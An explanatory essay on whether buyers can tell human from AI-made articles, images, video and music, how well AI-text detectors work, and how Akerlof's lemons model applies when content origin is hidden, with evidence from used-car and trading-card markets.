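# Unverifiable Origin and Trust in Information Markets: What Happens When Buyers Cannot Tell Human from Machine Work

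## What is provenance, and can buyers still tell human from machine work?

Provenance is the record of where a work came from and who has owned it. In the art trade, it means a painting's chain of owners back to the studio. An attribution is a narrower statement about who made the work, and it may be firm ("by Rembrandt") or qualified ("circle of Rembrandt"). Both now matter well outside the art trade, because AI systems produce articles, pictures, songs and video good enough to sell, and the buyer often gets a finished file with no record of where it came from.

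A gardening magazine pays a freelance writer $500 for an article on pruning pear trees, and the article reads well. The writer may have spent two days on it and drawn on twenty years of running an orchard, which would make it human work, meaning work made mainly by a person. Or the writer may have typed one sentence into a chatbot and tidied the result, which would make it machine work, made mainly by an AI system. If the writer dictated rough notes and had the chatbot turn them into paragraphs, the article is mixed work. The editor sees the same document in all three cases. Purchases like this are common in information markets, where people buy content, data, advice or evidence of ability.

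An editor in that position may want to know who made the article, how good it is, whether it is true, and whether the writer had the right to sell it. These are separate questions, though people tend to run them together. A chatbot can be right about pears when a conscientious gardener is wrong, and a good, accurate article written entirely by a human may still belong to a magazine that bought it earlier. Why, then, should a buyer who has a good article care who made it?

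One reason buyers care about origin is that it can be a clue to quality or effort. Until recently, writing a fluent article took a day or two and some knowledge of the subject, so an editor could treat fluency as a sign of care. A chatbot can write just as fluently in seconds, so an editor who learns that a person wrote an article gains evidence of care that the prose no longer provides.

Some buyers also care about origin for its own sake. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, describes such concerns as "process preferences", meaning preferences about how a thing was made rather than about the thing itself. Its leading example is the Marvel series *Secret Invasion*. Most viewers gave the opening credits little thought until the director said an AI system had generated them, which angered many. Some objected to a rich studio replacing artists' labour,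 while others found the result lazy.

Origin also affects who answers for the work and who owns it. If the pruning advice kills the trees or a sentence libels a nursery, the magazine wants a person who can explain where the claim came from. Ownership depends on origin more directly, because the US Copyright Office and American courts have concluded that only human-authored works qualify for copyright. In 2023 the Office refused to protect the AI-generated images in a comic book, though it allowed thin protection for the way the author had put the book together. A magazine that believes it has bought exclusive rights to machine work may therefore have bought something any rival can copy. The same rule gives sellers a financial reason not to disclose that a machine did the work.

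The writer knows how the article was produced and the editor does not. Economists call this asymmetric information, which occurs when a seller knows something about a good that the buyer cannot observe. The harm depends on when, if ever, the buyer finds out. It is small for goods that buyers can judge on inspection, such as a picture of a red barn. Buyers can judge a novel or a language course only after using it, but a disappointed customer can go elsewhere next time. Credence goods are the hardest case because buyers can never fully judge them. A patient who recovers from an operation, for example, still does not know whether it was necessary. The pear article has qualities of all three kinds. The editor can see at once whether it is readable, readers will find out over a few seasons whether the advice is sound, and the magazine's staff may never find out who wrote it.

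That last part assumes that buyers cannot tell an article's origin by examining it. George Akerlof's "lemons" argument, in which hidden quality drives good sellers out of a market, depends on the same assumption, which researchers have tested many times.

### Readers, viewers and listeners

Most people are bad at telling AI text from human text. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people sorted AI work from human work. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers had no confidence that people beat guessing. In six, with 916 participants, they concluded that people can tell. Ramos then calculated a confidence interval for each hit rate and found that only 2 of the 24 results for text were clearly above 50%, against 3 of 7 for images and all 3 for voices. The poor results are partly due to small samples, because Ramos based the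 intervals on the number of raters and several studies had fewer than ten, too few for even a decent score to be clearly above 50%. But in a larger test, *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news passages and gave human and machine passages practically the same scores, whichever of six models had produced the text.

A minority of readers do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or machine-written, with the machine versions generated by the leading models of the time. The majority vote of five annotators who used chatbots heavily for their own writing was wrong on one article. Warning people also helps. In one small experiment in Ramos's review, people who knew beforehand that their conversation partner might be a chatbot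 judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned. An editor reading submissions probably falls somewhere between the warned and unwarned groups, and few buyers will pay five people to check a $500 article.

Pictures give people more clues to their origin. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and found that 62% were correct. In a test described by Kellogg Insight, more than 50,000 participants recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used deliberately difficult pictures, and its 165 users were right 54% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) re-analysed data in which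 people judged single portraits, real or artificial, correctly about 85% of the time. An average like 62% depends as much on how researchers chose the images as on how well people can judge them.

Artificial video has quickly become hard to tell from real footage. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short silent clips each, half of them real footage of everyday scenes and half made with the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Viewers were right 62.5% of the time and did almost equally well on real and artificial clips. Detection also depends on how a clip was generated. The 87 participants in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) spotted 79% of clips that software had animated from a still image but only 43% of clips generated from a written description, which is worse than chance.

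People also misjudge how well they can tell human from machine work. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the least accurate quarter of participants got 45% right but had expected to get 59%, and they placed themselves around the 59th percentile when they were at the 13th. This is a problem for markets because the buyers who most need help checking a work's origin are among the least likely to think they need it.

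The most quoted figure on music is weak evidence of what listeners can hear. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music, based on a survey in which the polling firm Ipsos played three clips to 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), two of the clips were AI-generated and one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so a 3% success rate is worse than chance. These particular clips may have misled people, or the scoring may have been stricter than the headline suggests. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) provides better evidence. In a blind test, listeners heard one AI song and one human song and tried to tell them apart, and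 they did no better than guessing when the songs were paired at random.

### Software that judges the finished work

A buyer who checks work by eye or with software can make two kinds of error. The wrong-pass rate is the share of machine work that a check accepts as human, and the wrong-rejection rate is the share of human work that it rejects. Xue and colleagues' viewers accepted about 38% of the AI clips as real and rejected about 37% of the real clips. A detector, which is software that estimates from the work alone whether an AI system made it, can be measured by the same two rates. On text, the best detectors now do far better than people.

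Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, describe the trade-off between wrong rejections and wrong passes. A detector gives each text a score, *s*, and the user picks a threshold, τ, at or above which a text counts as machine work. The wrong-rejection rate is the probability that *s* ≥ τ when a person wrote the text, and the wrong-pass rate is the probability that *s* < τ when a machine did. Raising τ rejects fewer human texts but lets more machine work through. Jabarian and Imas suggest first capping the wrong-rejection rate, say at 0.5%, and then measuring how much machine work the detector still catches. They tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one on 1,992 human passages, from news stories to résumés, and on matching passages from four AI models. Only Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, met the 0.5% cap without losing its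 ability to detect machine text.

The research group Epoch AI repeated the exercise with versions from June 2026 and made the task harder. It took 495 passages that 99 established authors had written before 2022 and asked three leading models to write on similar topics, once from a plain prompt of a few words and once after reading five of an author's passages with instructions to imitate them.

| Epoch AI's test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
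|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI text missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI imitation of an author missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Five sample passages are enough to get a good deal of machine-written text past a detector, and any freelancer with a body of past work has that many.

A buyer may not need special software. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave general-purpose AI models a single document and a simple question about who wrote it. Across about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the newer Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of wholly AI-generated texts while flagging about one human text in 10,000. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker, but the paper found that the general models performed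 as well as Pangram and were cheaper, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costing $27 per 1,000 documents against $376 for Pangram. Errors rose on newer material. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram labelled human, though some of those flags may be correct, since nobody can confirm who wrote the articles.

Performance can also fall suddenly when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before the ChatGPT era. Pangram 3.3.2, the version Epoch AI tested, wrongly flagged 1 human abstract in 5,000. The share of AI rewrites it passed as human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Rewrites of human abstracts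 are a harder test than the text Epoch AI generated from plain prompts, and Pangram has since retired version 3.3.2. But detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained themselves showed the same pattern. One trained only on Meta's earlier models caught over 99% of rewrites by the version just before Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

Using more detectors doesn't solve the problem either. Running 23 of them side by side, one per model version, caught nearly all the machine-written abstracts but also flagged 11.9% of the human ones. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the abstracts Muse-Glimmer wrote.

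Detectors that examine only the finished work are much less reliable on video and images than on text. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) reports results for seven specialised video detectors. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real footage, six of them caught 1.5% or less of the manipulated clips, and the best caught 14%. For still images, *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) shows that detectors perform worse on the newest generators; one missed 61% of the natural-looking scenes from GPT Image 2. Signed records and hidden marks work differently, because a camera or generator adds them when it creates the file.

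### Edited and mixed work

Most of these tests compare wholly human work with wholly machine work, and the freelancer who dictated notes about pear trees fits neither category. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) asks what a text's final wording can reveal about the process that produced it. Desai and colleagues partly answer this by separating a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what its author decided to say. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the leading closed models judged the prose correctly in 77–81% of cases and the ideas in 96–99%. Prose is harder to judge partly because the benchmark counts any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. The reverse case is more worrying for a buyer who pays for expertise. When a person wrote up a model's ideas in their own words, the prose correctly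 looked human, but models varied widely in how often they recognised the ideas as artificial, from 30% of cases for Gemini 4 Argon to 98% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Trained detectors also have trouble with light editing, though researchers disagree about how much. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, but after the rewrite they flagged 64% and 38% of them. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had models polish human-written peer reviews, and the same two products labelled only 3.1% and 3.4% of the results "AI".

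Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the teams' methods. Karr and colleagues counted every text with a score of at least one half, and their prompt invited substantial rewriting. Saha and colleagues told the model to preserve the content, discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter, and left "Mixed" verdicts out of the count. How buyers treat "Mixed" verdicts also matters. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's wrong-rejection rate rose tenfold when "Mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted as AI use. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce a rule that allows AI polishing but forbids AI drafting, and this would apply to a magazine with such a rule for its freelancers.

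Sellers who want to hide machine work can buy "humanizers", programs that rewrite text to get it past detectors. Here too the results depend on the tool. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas found that StealthGPT barely affected Pangram. In Saha and colleagues' tests of adversarial paraphrasing, Pangram still marked 93% of fully AI-generated reviews as "AI" or "Mixed". If Karr and colleagues' result holds for ordinary commissioned writing, an honest writer who polishes a draft is more likely to be flagged than a dishonest one who pays for a humanizer.

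Some writers are also more likely than others to have their work wrongly rejected. Schnell recalls a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Of these essays, 89 were flagged as AI-generated by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Detectors have improved a great deal since then. But Desai and colleagues found their very low rates of wrong rejection using only English documents, after excluding material that might have involved machine translation, so those rates are little reassurance to people writing in a second language.

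### How far to trust a flag

An editor who knows a detector's exact error rates still needs to know what share of submissions is machine work to judge how far to trust a single flag.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine work and wrongly flags 1% of human work, and a magazine runs 1,000 submissions through it. If 30% of them are machine-made, the detector flags 285 of the 300 machine pieces and 7 of the 700 human ones. Seven flags out of 292 are wrong, or about 2%. Now suppose only 2% are machine-made. The detector flags 19 of the 20 machine pieces and about 10 of the 980 human ones, and about 34% of the flags are wrong. The detector is the same in both cases, and so is its accuracy. In general, if *m* is the machine-made share, *c* the share of machine work the detector catches and *r* its wrong-rejection rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

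*r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + *cm*].

When machine work is rare, the share of flags that are wrong depends almost entirely on *r*, the rate at which human work is wrongly flagged. In the pile with 2% machine work, a detector that caught 97% of that work and had the one-in-10,000 rate that Desai and colleagues measured would be wrong in only about 0.5% of its flags. With the 4% rate that Epoch AI found for Originality.ai, about 65% of flags would be wrong. A buyer who judged the same pile by eye, with the error rates of Xue and colleagues' viewers, would accuse about 358 honest sellers to catch 12 dishonest ones.

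The share of AI-generated work varies widely between markets. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. The figure was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. They also cite an audit of American newspapers from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9% of articles. Deezer put fully AI-generated tracks at 34% of its daily uploads in November 2025. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work is tolerable at Deezer's share. At the newspapers' share, about one flag in ten would be wrong, which is a lot if a writer loses a client over each flag.

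Checking one detector's result with a second is of limited help, because the two can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled 108 of 500 newspaper articles human after an earlier version of Pangram had labelled all 500 AI. Since nobody knows who wrote those articles, there is no way to tell which detector was right.

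Checking several pieces by the same person also changes the rate of wrong rejections. If one flag among four pieces is enough to reject a writer, a 1% rate becomes nearly 4%, provided the errors are independent. Requiring several flags lowers the rate. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference screened its 2026 position papers by how much of each paper Pangram flagged, and rejected 178 of them, 18.4% of the track, for substantial AI use. Saha and colleagues think it improbable that a merely polished paper would fail such a test if errors in different passages are independent. They add that an author's own style might trigger the detector in every passage, but they have no evidence on whether it does.

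## When does hidden origin make a market unravel?

Editors who know that some machine work gets past them will pay every freelancer a little less to allow for it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how such a discount can empty a market. After a year, a car's owner knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who often keeps it, so most of the cars that change hands are lemons.

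With many grades of quality the result is more extreme. Suppose quality *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at *q*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*q*. If everyone knew the quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides. Now suppose buyers see only the price, *p*. Owners offer only the cars they value at *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, and the average car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer. Because this is less than *p* at any price, nothing sells.

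The market collapses in steps. The price starts at 1.5, which is what the average car is worth to a buyer. Owners whose cars are worth more than 1.5 to them withdraw. The remaining cars average 0.75 in quality and are worth 1.125 to a buyer, so the price falls to 1.125 and more owners withdraw. The price falls by a quarter each round and is below 0.09 after ten rounds. No buyer is cheated, but sales that would have benefited both sides never happen, and Akerlof puts that loss at half a unit of value per car.

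The market collapses this completely only if some cars are nearly worthless. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) shows that if quality can fall to zero, buyers must be willing to pay more than twice the average quality to prevent the collapse. If the minimum quality is above zero, paying slightly more than the average is enough to keep some trade going. In Akerlof's example, if the worst car has quality *a*, the price settles at 3*a*. When the worst car has quality 0.2, the price is 0.6 and about 22% of the cars sell. When it has quality two-thirds, every car sells.

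### Human and machine articles at one price

A simpler version with only two qualities suits human and machine work better. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, explains that the market collapses when the good product is worth more to its sellers than the average product is worth to buyers, because those sellers then leave.

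Suppose magazines buy gardening articles. A human article is worth $100 to them and costs $70 to make, including what the writer could have earned elsewhere in that time. A machine article is worth $20 and costs $2. Editors cannot tell them apart but know the share of human articles, *h*. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (2025) describes the standard model, in which buyers can freely enter the market and bid the price up to the good's expected worth. Here that is 100*h* + 20(1 − *h*) = 20 + 80*h* dollars. Human writers cover their costs only if this price is at least $70, which requires *h* to be at least 62.5%.

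| Human share of articles | Price | Profit on a human article | Profit on a machine article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $30 | $98 |
| 90% | $92 | $22 | $90 |
| 75% | $80 | $10 | $78 |
| 62.5% | $70 | $0 | $68 |
| 50% | $60 | −$10 | $58 |
| 0% | $20 | none made | $18 |

The table also shows why *h* tends to fall. Machine articles are more profitable than human ones at every price, and a person can produce hundreds of them in the time a writer needs for one. In a market with 900 human articles and 100 machine ones, the price is $92, and the human writers stay until there are 540 machine articles. The extra 440 cost the machine sellers $880 in total. No single machine seller has a reason to hold back, since one more article earns its seller about $70 and lowers everyone's price by only a few cents. Akerlof makes the same point about quality in general, that the reward for supplying a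 good product goes mostly to all the sellers whose average quality it raises.

In this version all the human writers leave at once because they all have the same costs. Suppose instead that a third of the 900 have costs of $50, a third $70 and a third $85. When the number of machine articles reaches 208, the price falls just below $85 and the $85 writers leave. This lowers the human share, and the price drops to about $79. The $70 writers leave when there are 361 machine articles, which cuts the price to about $56, and the $50 writers leave at 501. After that the price is $20. Each departure helps cause the next, so the market unravels in the full sense.

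With these numbers, the market loses value when human writers leave. A human article creates $30 of gain (100 − 70) and a machine article only $18 (20 − 2), so the market loses $12 each time a machine article replaces a human one. If the models improve until a machine article is worth $45, the price becomes 45 + 55*h*, and human writers leave when their share drops below about 45%. A machine article then creates $43 of gain, so each replacement adds $13.

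That calculation assumes that magazines need a fixed number of articles. A magazine that would have bought both kinds loses the whole $30 when the human one disappears. The calculation also treats all buyers as the same, but a magazine whose readers refuse machine work loses even if the total rises. Still, human sellers can leave a market without making it worse overall. The University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* (2026) describes a market study consistent with this. Its researchers found that low-quality AI content hurts both consumers and professional creators, but that good enough AI content could eventually help both.

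### The conditions for unravelling

Hidden origin does this kind of damage only if buyers value human and machine work differently. In the example, once a machine article is worth $70 to buyers, the average price can't fall below a human writer's costs, whatever the mix of human and machine articles. An editor who needs exclusive copyright, or whose readers object to machine work on principle, may value two equally well-written articles very differently.

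For the market to unravel, buyers must also be unable to tell human articles from machine ones. Suppose editors use a detector that catches 95% of machine articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and they buy only what passes. Human writers then stay in the market until their share of submissions drops to about 8%, compared with 62.5% without the detector. But the detector has to keep catching machine articles as models improve. If it passes 80% of them, as Pangram did with rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, human writers leave when their share falls to about 57%, so the detector barely helps.

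Hidden origin makes a market unravel only if sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof notes that if both sides have the same imperfect estimate of quality, the market works much as it would with full information. For example, a dealer who buys the archive of a defunct website without knowing which pages a chatbot wrote has no reason to hold back the good ones.

For the market to unravel, sellers of human work must have something better to do than sell at the average price. A retired gardener willing to write for $15 stays in the market when the price is $20. A photographer with 10,000 pictures on a hard drive has already paid to make them and may keep selling them at almost any price. In a market with large back catalogues, the number of human works for sale can therefore stay high for years after people have stopped making new ones.

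Repeat business can keep sellers honest. A writer whom an editor trusts gets $100 an article and makes $30. Sending in a chatbot's work once instead makes $98, which is $68 more. If the editor always finds out and drops the writer, cheating loses the writer money as long as the editor would otherwise have bought at least three more articles. If the editor finds out only one time in four, that minimum rises to ten. If the editor never finds out, which is quite possible when the cheating is about who or what wrote the article, repeat business gives no protection. Akerlof saw brand names as giving customers the same protection with a company they visit only once. Chain restaurants cluster along highways, he suggested, because travellers know the chain even though they don't know the town.

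A guarantee can also replace trust, because it moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. Suppose the writer promises to pay a penalty if an article is found to be machine work, and one machine-written article in ten is detected. The penalty has to be more than $680 to outweigh the $68 gained by cheating. An honest writer who faces a 1% chance of a false accusation then expects to lose at least $6.80 an article, more than a fifth of a $30 profit. The guarantee is only as good as the evidence available to settle a dispute, which is why Akerlof also discusses licensing, where a third party vouches for the seller.

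A market unravels when human work is worth more to buyers and costs more to make, buyers can't tell it from machine work, and neither repeat business nor guarantees keep sellers honest. These conditions fit an anonymous website that buys articles from strangers quite well, but fit a magazine with twelve regular contributors poorly.

### Harms that resemble a lemons problem

Some of the damage that cheap AI work does to human sellers would happen even if every article carried an accurate label, although people often describe any such damage as a lemons problem.

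Human sellers may lose to a cheaper substitute even when buyers know who wrote what. Suppose the gardening articles are all correctly labelled, a magazine needs only one, and competition among machine sellers lowers their price to $2. A machine article worth $20 then leaves the magazine $18 better off. A human article sold at cost leaves it $30 better off, so human writers keep the business and can charge up to $82. With these numbers, only hidden origin drives them out. If the machine article is worth $45, it leaves the magazine $43 better off, and a human writer would have to charge $57 or less to compete, which is below cost. Once a machine article is worth more than $32, human writers lose this customer even with correct labels, so better records of origin won't bring the customer back.

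Real cases of substitution are easy to find. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied an image marketplace that accepted AI images labeled as such, so any sales human artists lost to AI there went to images that buyers could see were AI-made. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) finds that titles with substantial AI content took revenue and top rankings from human-written books on Amazon through volume, without competing on quality.

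Volume can also cause congestion, which raises the cost of finding good work. Suppose an editor can tell a good article from a poor one perfectly, but only by reading it, and each reading takes $3 worth of time. If a share *h* of articles is human, finding one takes 1/*h* readings on average. That costs $4.80 when 62.5% of articles are human and $30 when 10% are. Since $30 is the entire gain from buying a human article, the editor gives up looking, even though nobody is fooled and no average price drives anyone out. A label helps only if the editor, or the editor's software, can check it before reading.

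Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model this effect, which they call information pollution. A consumer who values quality at θ gets θ*q* − *p* − β ln(1 + η*D*) from a work of quality *q* at price *p*, where *D* is the volume of AI work in the market, η is a scaling factor and β is how much the clutter bothers people. The last term applies to everyone, including people who buy only human work. If β is high enough, making AI cheaper lowers total welfare even though prices fall. In their proposition titled "Pollution-Induced Unraveling", consumers leave because the clutter puts them off, which is not the cause Akerlof described. The size of the effect depends on β, which they assume rather than measure. They also tune their simulation so that some but not all human creators survive, so that survival is not a finding.

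Machine work can also destroy a signal of ability. Editors used to learn something about a writer from a good sample article, which was useful even if the sample was never published. Michael Spence showed that an action reveals ability only if it is sufficiently easier for able people than for others. With a chatbot, anyone can produce a polished sample with almost no effort, so an editor may receive a good article and still hire the wrong writer. Buyers of articles can avoid this harm by judging the article itself, but employers, universities and others who judge people by their work cannot.

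Work samples can still reveal ability when buyers can't tell who made them. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers of different ability who submit work to employers, who later pay them according to the skill they infer from it. Workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own without employers knowing. If workers can buy output but not sell their own, there is an equilibrium in which employers still learn everyone's ability, because abler workers produce more from the same effort and so can submit more. But less able workers also submit more than before, so unless AI is very cheap, the ablest have to work harder to stand out. When workers can also sell output and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work, and they put too little effort into building skill.

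In this model the harm depends on what the work itself is worth. In education, where a submitted essay has no market value, no student gains and most lose in the equilibrium where employers learn everyone's ability. If the output is valuable and AI is cheap enough, all workers gain. The model leaves out differences in skill at using AI, so we can learn little from it about employers who want that skill.

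### How well the lemons model fits generative AI

Howell and Potgieter (2023), in *AI-generated lemons*, were early to apply Akerlof's idea to AI text, looking at scientific journals and social media platforms. Their main concern is that masses of poor but extremely cheap text will crowd out better writing. They also call the difficulty of identifying human authorship a variation on the lemons problem, and suggest a credible signal of the creator's authenticity as a remedy. They cite the framework in Giannakas and Fulton's *On the market for “Lemons”* (2020), which starts from the prediction that a low-quality product will drive out a better one when consumers can't observe quality before buying and using it.

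For this to be a lemons problem, good authors would have to receive an average reward that falls as poor text arrives. That is plausible on a social media platform if readers respond to the poor text by trusting every author a little less. The lemons model fits journals less well, because a journal rarely pays its authors and its referees judge each paper on its merits. The extra submissions mainly take up referees' time. This is a congestion problem, and proof of human authorship would help only if human papers were reliably better or if requiring it reduced the number of submissions.

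*EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion of the art market* (De Cooman, 2025) states the conditions more explicitly. Human and machine art must differ in value and be impossible to tell apart, which gives sellers of machine work a reason to pass it off as human. De Cooman argues that the lemons in the art trade are works with the wrong origin, however beautiful they are. The same painting, *Salvator Mundi*, sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy and for $450.3 million in 2017 as a Leonardo.

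The evidence that buyers value machine art less is thin. De Cooman cites five auctions, the doubtful copyright in art made with AI, and a 2020 experiment that found a bias against such art. The first work auctioned, *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, sold for more than 43 times its high estimate. Of the next four, one went unsold, one sold within its estimates, one at its upper estimate and one above it. De Cooman concedes that five auctions can't establish a trend. They also include no comparison with similar human works, so they are better evidence that the novelty wore off than that buyers penalize machine origin.

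De Cooman's conditions are enough to show that human artists will be underpaid, but artists will leave only if the lower price is less than their costs or what they could earn elsewhere. De Cooman thinks the structure of the art market makes collapse unlikely and expects lasting misallocation instead. That seems right for galleries and auction houses, where sellers have reputations to protect and authentication is routine, but the argument is less reassuring for illustrators who sell to strangers online.

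*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) applies the idea to data sold for training AI models. Model collapse is the loss of quality that can follow when models train on the output of earlier models. Data producers know how much of their data is human, and human data becomes more valuable as the share of machine data grows. The range of quality is fixed for Akerlof's cars, but here the market itself determines the share of machine data, as in the gardening example. One theorem states that if origin is private information, no scheme that relies only on what producers reveal can always produce the best allocation.

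The model assumes that machine data makes models worse and that buyers can't identify it. The first would be a problem even with perfect labels, because a company that trains on cheap machine data and releases the output damages the pool of data that others use. Some of the results are hard to accept. The cost of hidden information is λρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the machine share and λ is a penalty that the author sets at 0.30. This cost is zero when all the data is machine-made, even if human producers left because buyers couldn't recognise their work, which is the loss Akerlof described. The recommended subsidy for human data also shrinks as the weight on collapse increases, although one would expect it to grow. The author also treats origin as detectable when discussing limitations, although the theorem assumes that it is private. The paper describes the worry about training data reasonably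 well, but its figures for the best subsidy are not a basis for policy.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) applies the lemons model to AI systems themselves, whose quality is unknown to the people deciding which one to rely on. These buyers want to know whether a system is accurate, and a record of who made it would not settle that.

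## What happened in other markets where buyers could not see quality?

Like buyers, researchers who test Akerlof's argument in a real market can't see quality. *The Market for Used Cars* describes two ways they have found round this. Some check whether the cars people sell are worse than the cars they keep. Others check whether goods that buyers have more reason to distrust sell for less than similar goods. Either result would point to adverse selection, in which sellers of better goods leave because buyers pay only an average price.

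### Used vehicles

In 1982 Eric Bond compared pickup trucks bought new with pickup trucks bought used. He chose pickups because a 1977 US census survey had recorded their repairs. If the used market is mostly lemons, the trucks bought used should need more repairs. *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* (Genesove, 1993) summarizes Bond's work as finding adverse selection only among older vehicles. James Lacko found the same pattern when he compared cars bought from friends or relatives with cars bought through newspaper advertisements. But a later dissertation, *Lemons in the used car market*, found that cars acquired used needed no more spending on maintenance than cars of similar age acquired new.

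Economists who studied all the 1985 cars registered in one Swiss canton found that the cars put up for sale were worse than the rest, and that buyers were unsure of the quality of what they were buying. They tested for both because a buyer may knowingly choose a worn-out car for its low price, so worse quality alone would not show that anyone had been misled.

Genesove used prices instead, at an American auction where dealers sell used cars to one another. Suppose two dealers each take in ten old cars as trade-ins. One has little use for old cars and sends nine to auction, so some of them are good. The other sells old cars for a living and sends only two, probably the worst two. Bidders who can't judge the cars should pay more for the first dealer's cars.

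New-car dealers, who also sell used cars, resemble the first dealer, and dealers who sell only used cars resemble the second. In a postal survey that 83 dealers answered, new-car dealers said they sold 55% of their 1984 trade-ins wholesale, against 28% for used-car dealers. For 1988 cars the figures were almost the same. Genesove then recorded the winning bids on 893 cars in the summer of 1989 and ran a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a good, such as a car's model, age or mileage, adds to or subtracts from its price. As he had predicted, new-car dealers received about 17%, or $400, more for 1984 cars and no significant premium on 1988 cars. He had also predicted a premium on 1985 cars, but found no significant one. When he let the value of having had a single owner vary with the car's age, the 1984 premium shrank to 14% and was significant only at the 7% level.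 He called the evidence weak.

Age probably explains some of this pattern, since a one-year-old car has had little time to develop faults that only its seller knows about. Dealers also have an honest reason to sell, since they can't find retail customers for everything they take in. In Genesove's model, trade would be impossible without that reason, because owners would offer only the cars they wanted to get rid of. Such auctions sold about 5 million vehicles in the United States and Canada in 1987, so any adverse selection didn't come close to closing the market.

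### Baseball cards with and without a grade

Baseball cards allow a more direct test, because professional graders can measure their quality. Graders score the condition of a card's corners, edges, surface and printing out of ten, and small differences in grade can change the price sharply. In July 2001 a price guide's lower figure for one Ken Griffey Jr. card was $60 in grade 8, $150 in grade 9 and $1,200 in grade 10. Someone buying an ungraded card on eBay had only the seller's description and perhaps a blurry scan, which might show a different card.

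*Price, Quality and Reputation* (Jin and Kato, 2005) tracked eBay auctions of five well-known trading cards for seven months. Sellers who claimed their ungraded cards were high quality were paid 33–51% more than sellers who made modest claims or none. Jin and Kato then bought ungraded cards from both groups and had them graded. The cards from sellers who claimed high quality were no better on average, and those sellers were more likely to send a counterfeit or nothing.

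This differs from Akerlof's market, where buyers know the average quality and lower their offers to match. Here some buyers believed what they read and paid extra, so the worst sellers benefited from hidden quality. A magazine is in much the same position if it pays more for an article because the writer promises that no chatbot was involved, and it has no way to check.

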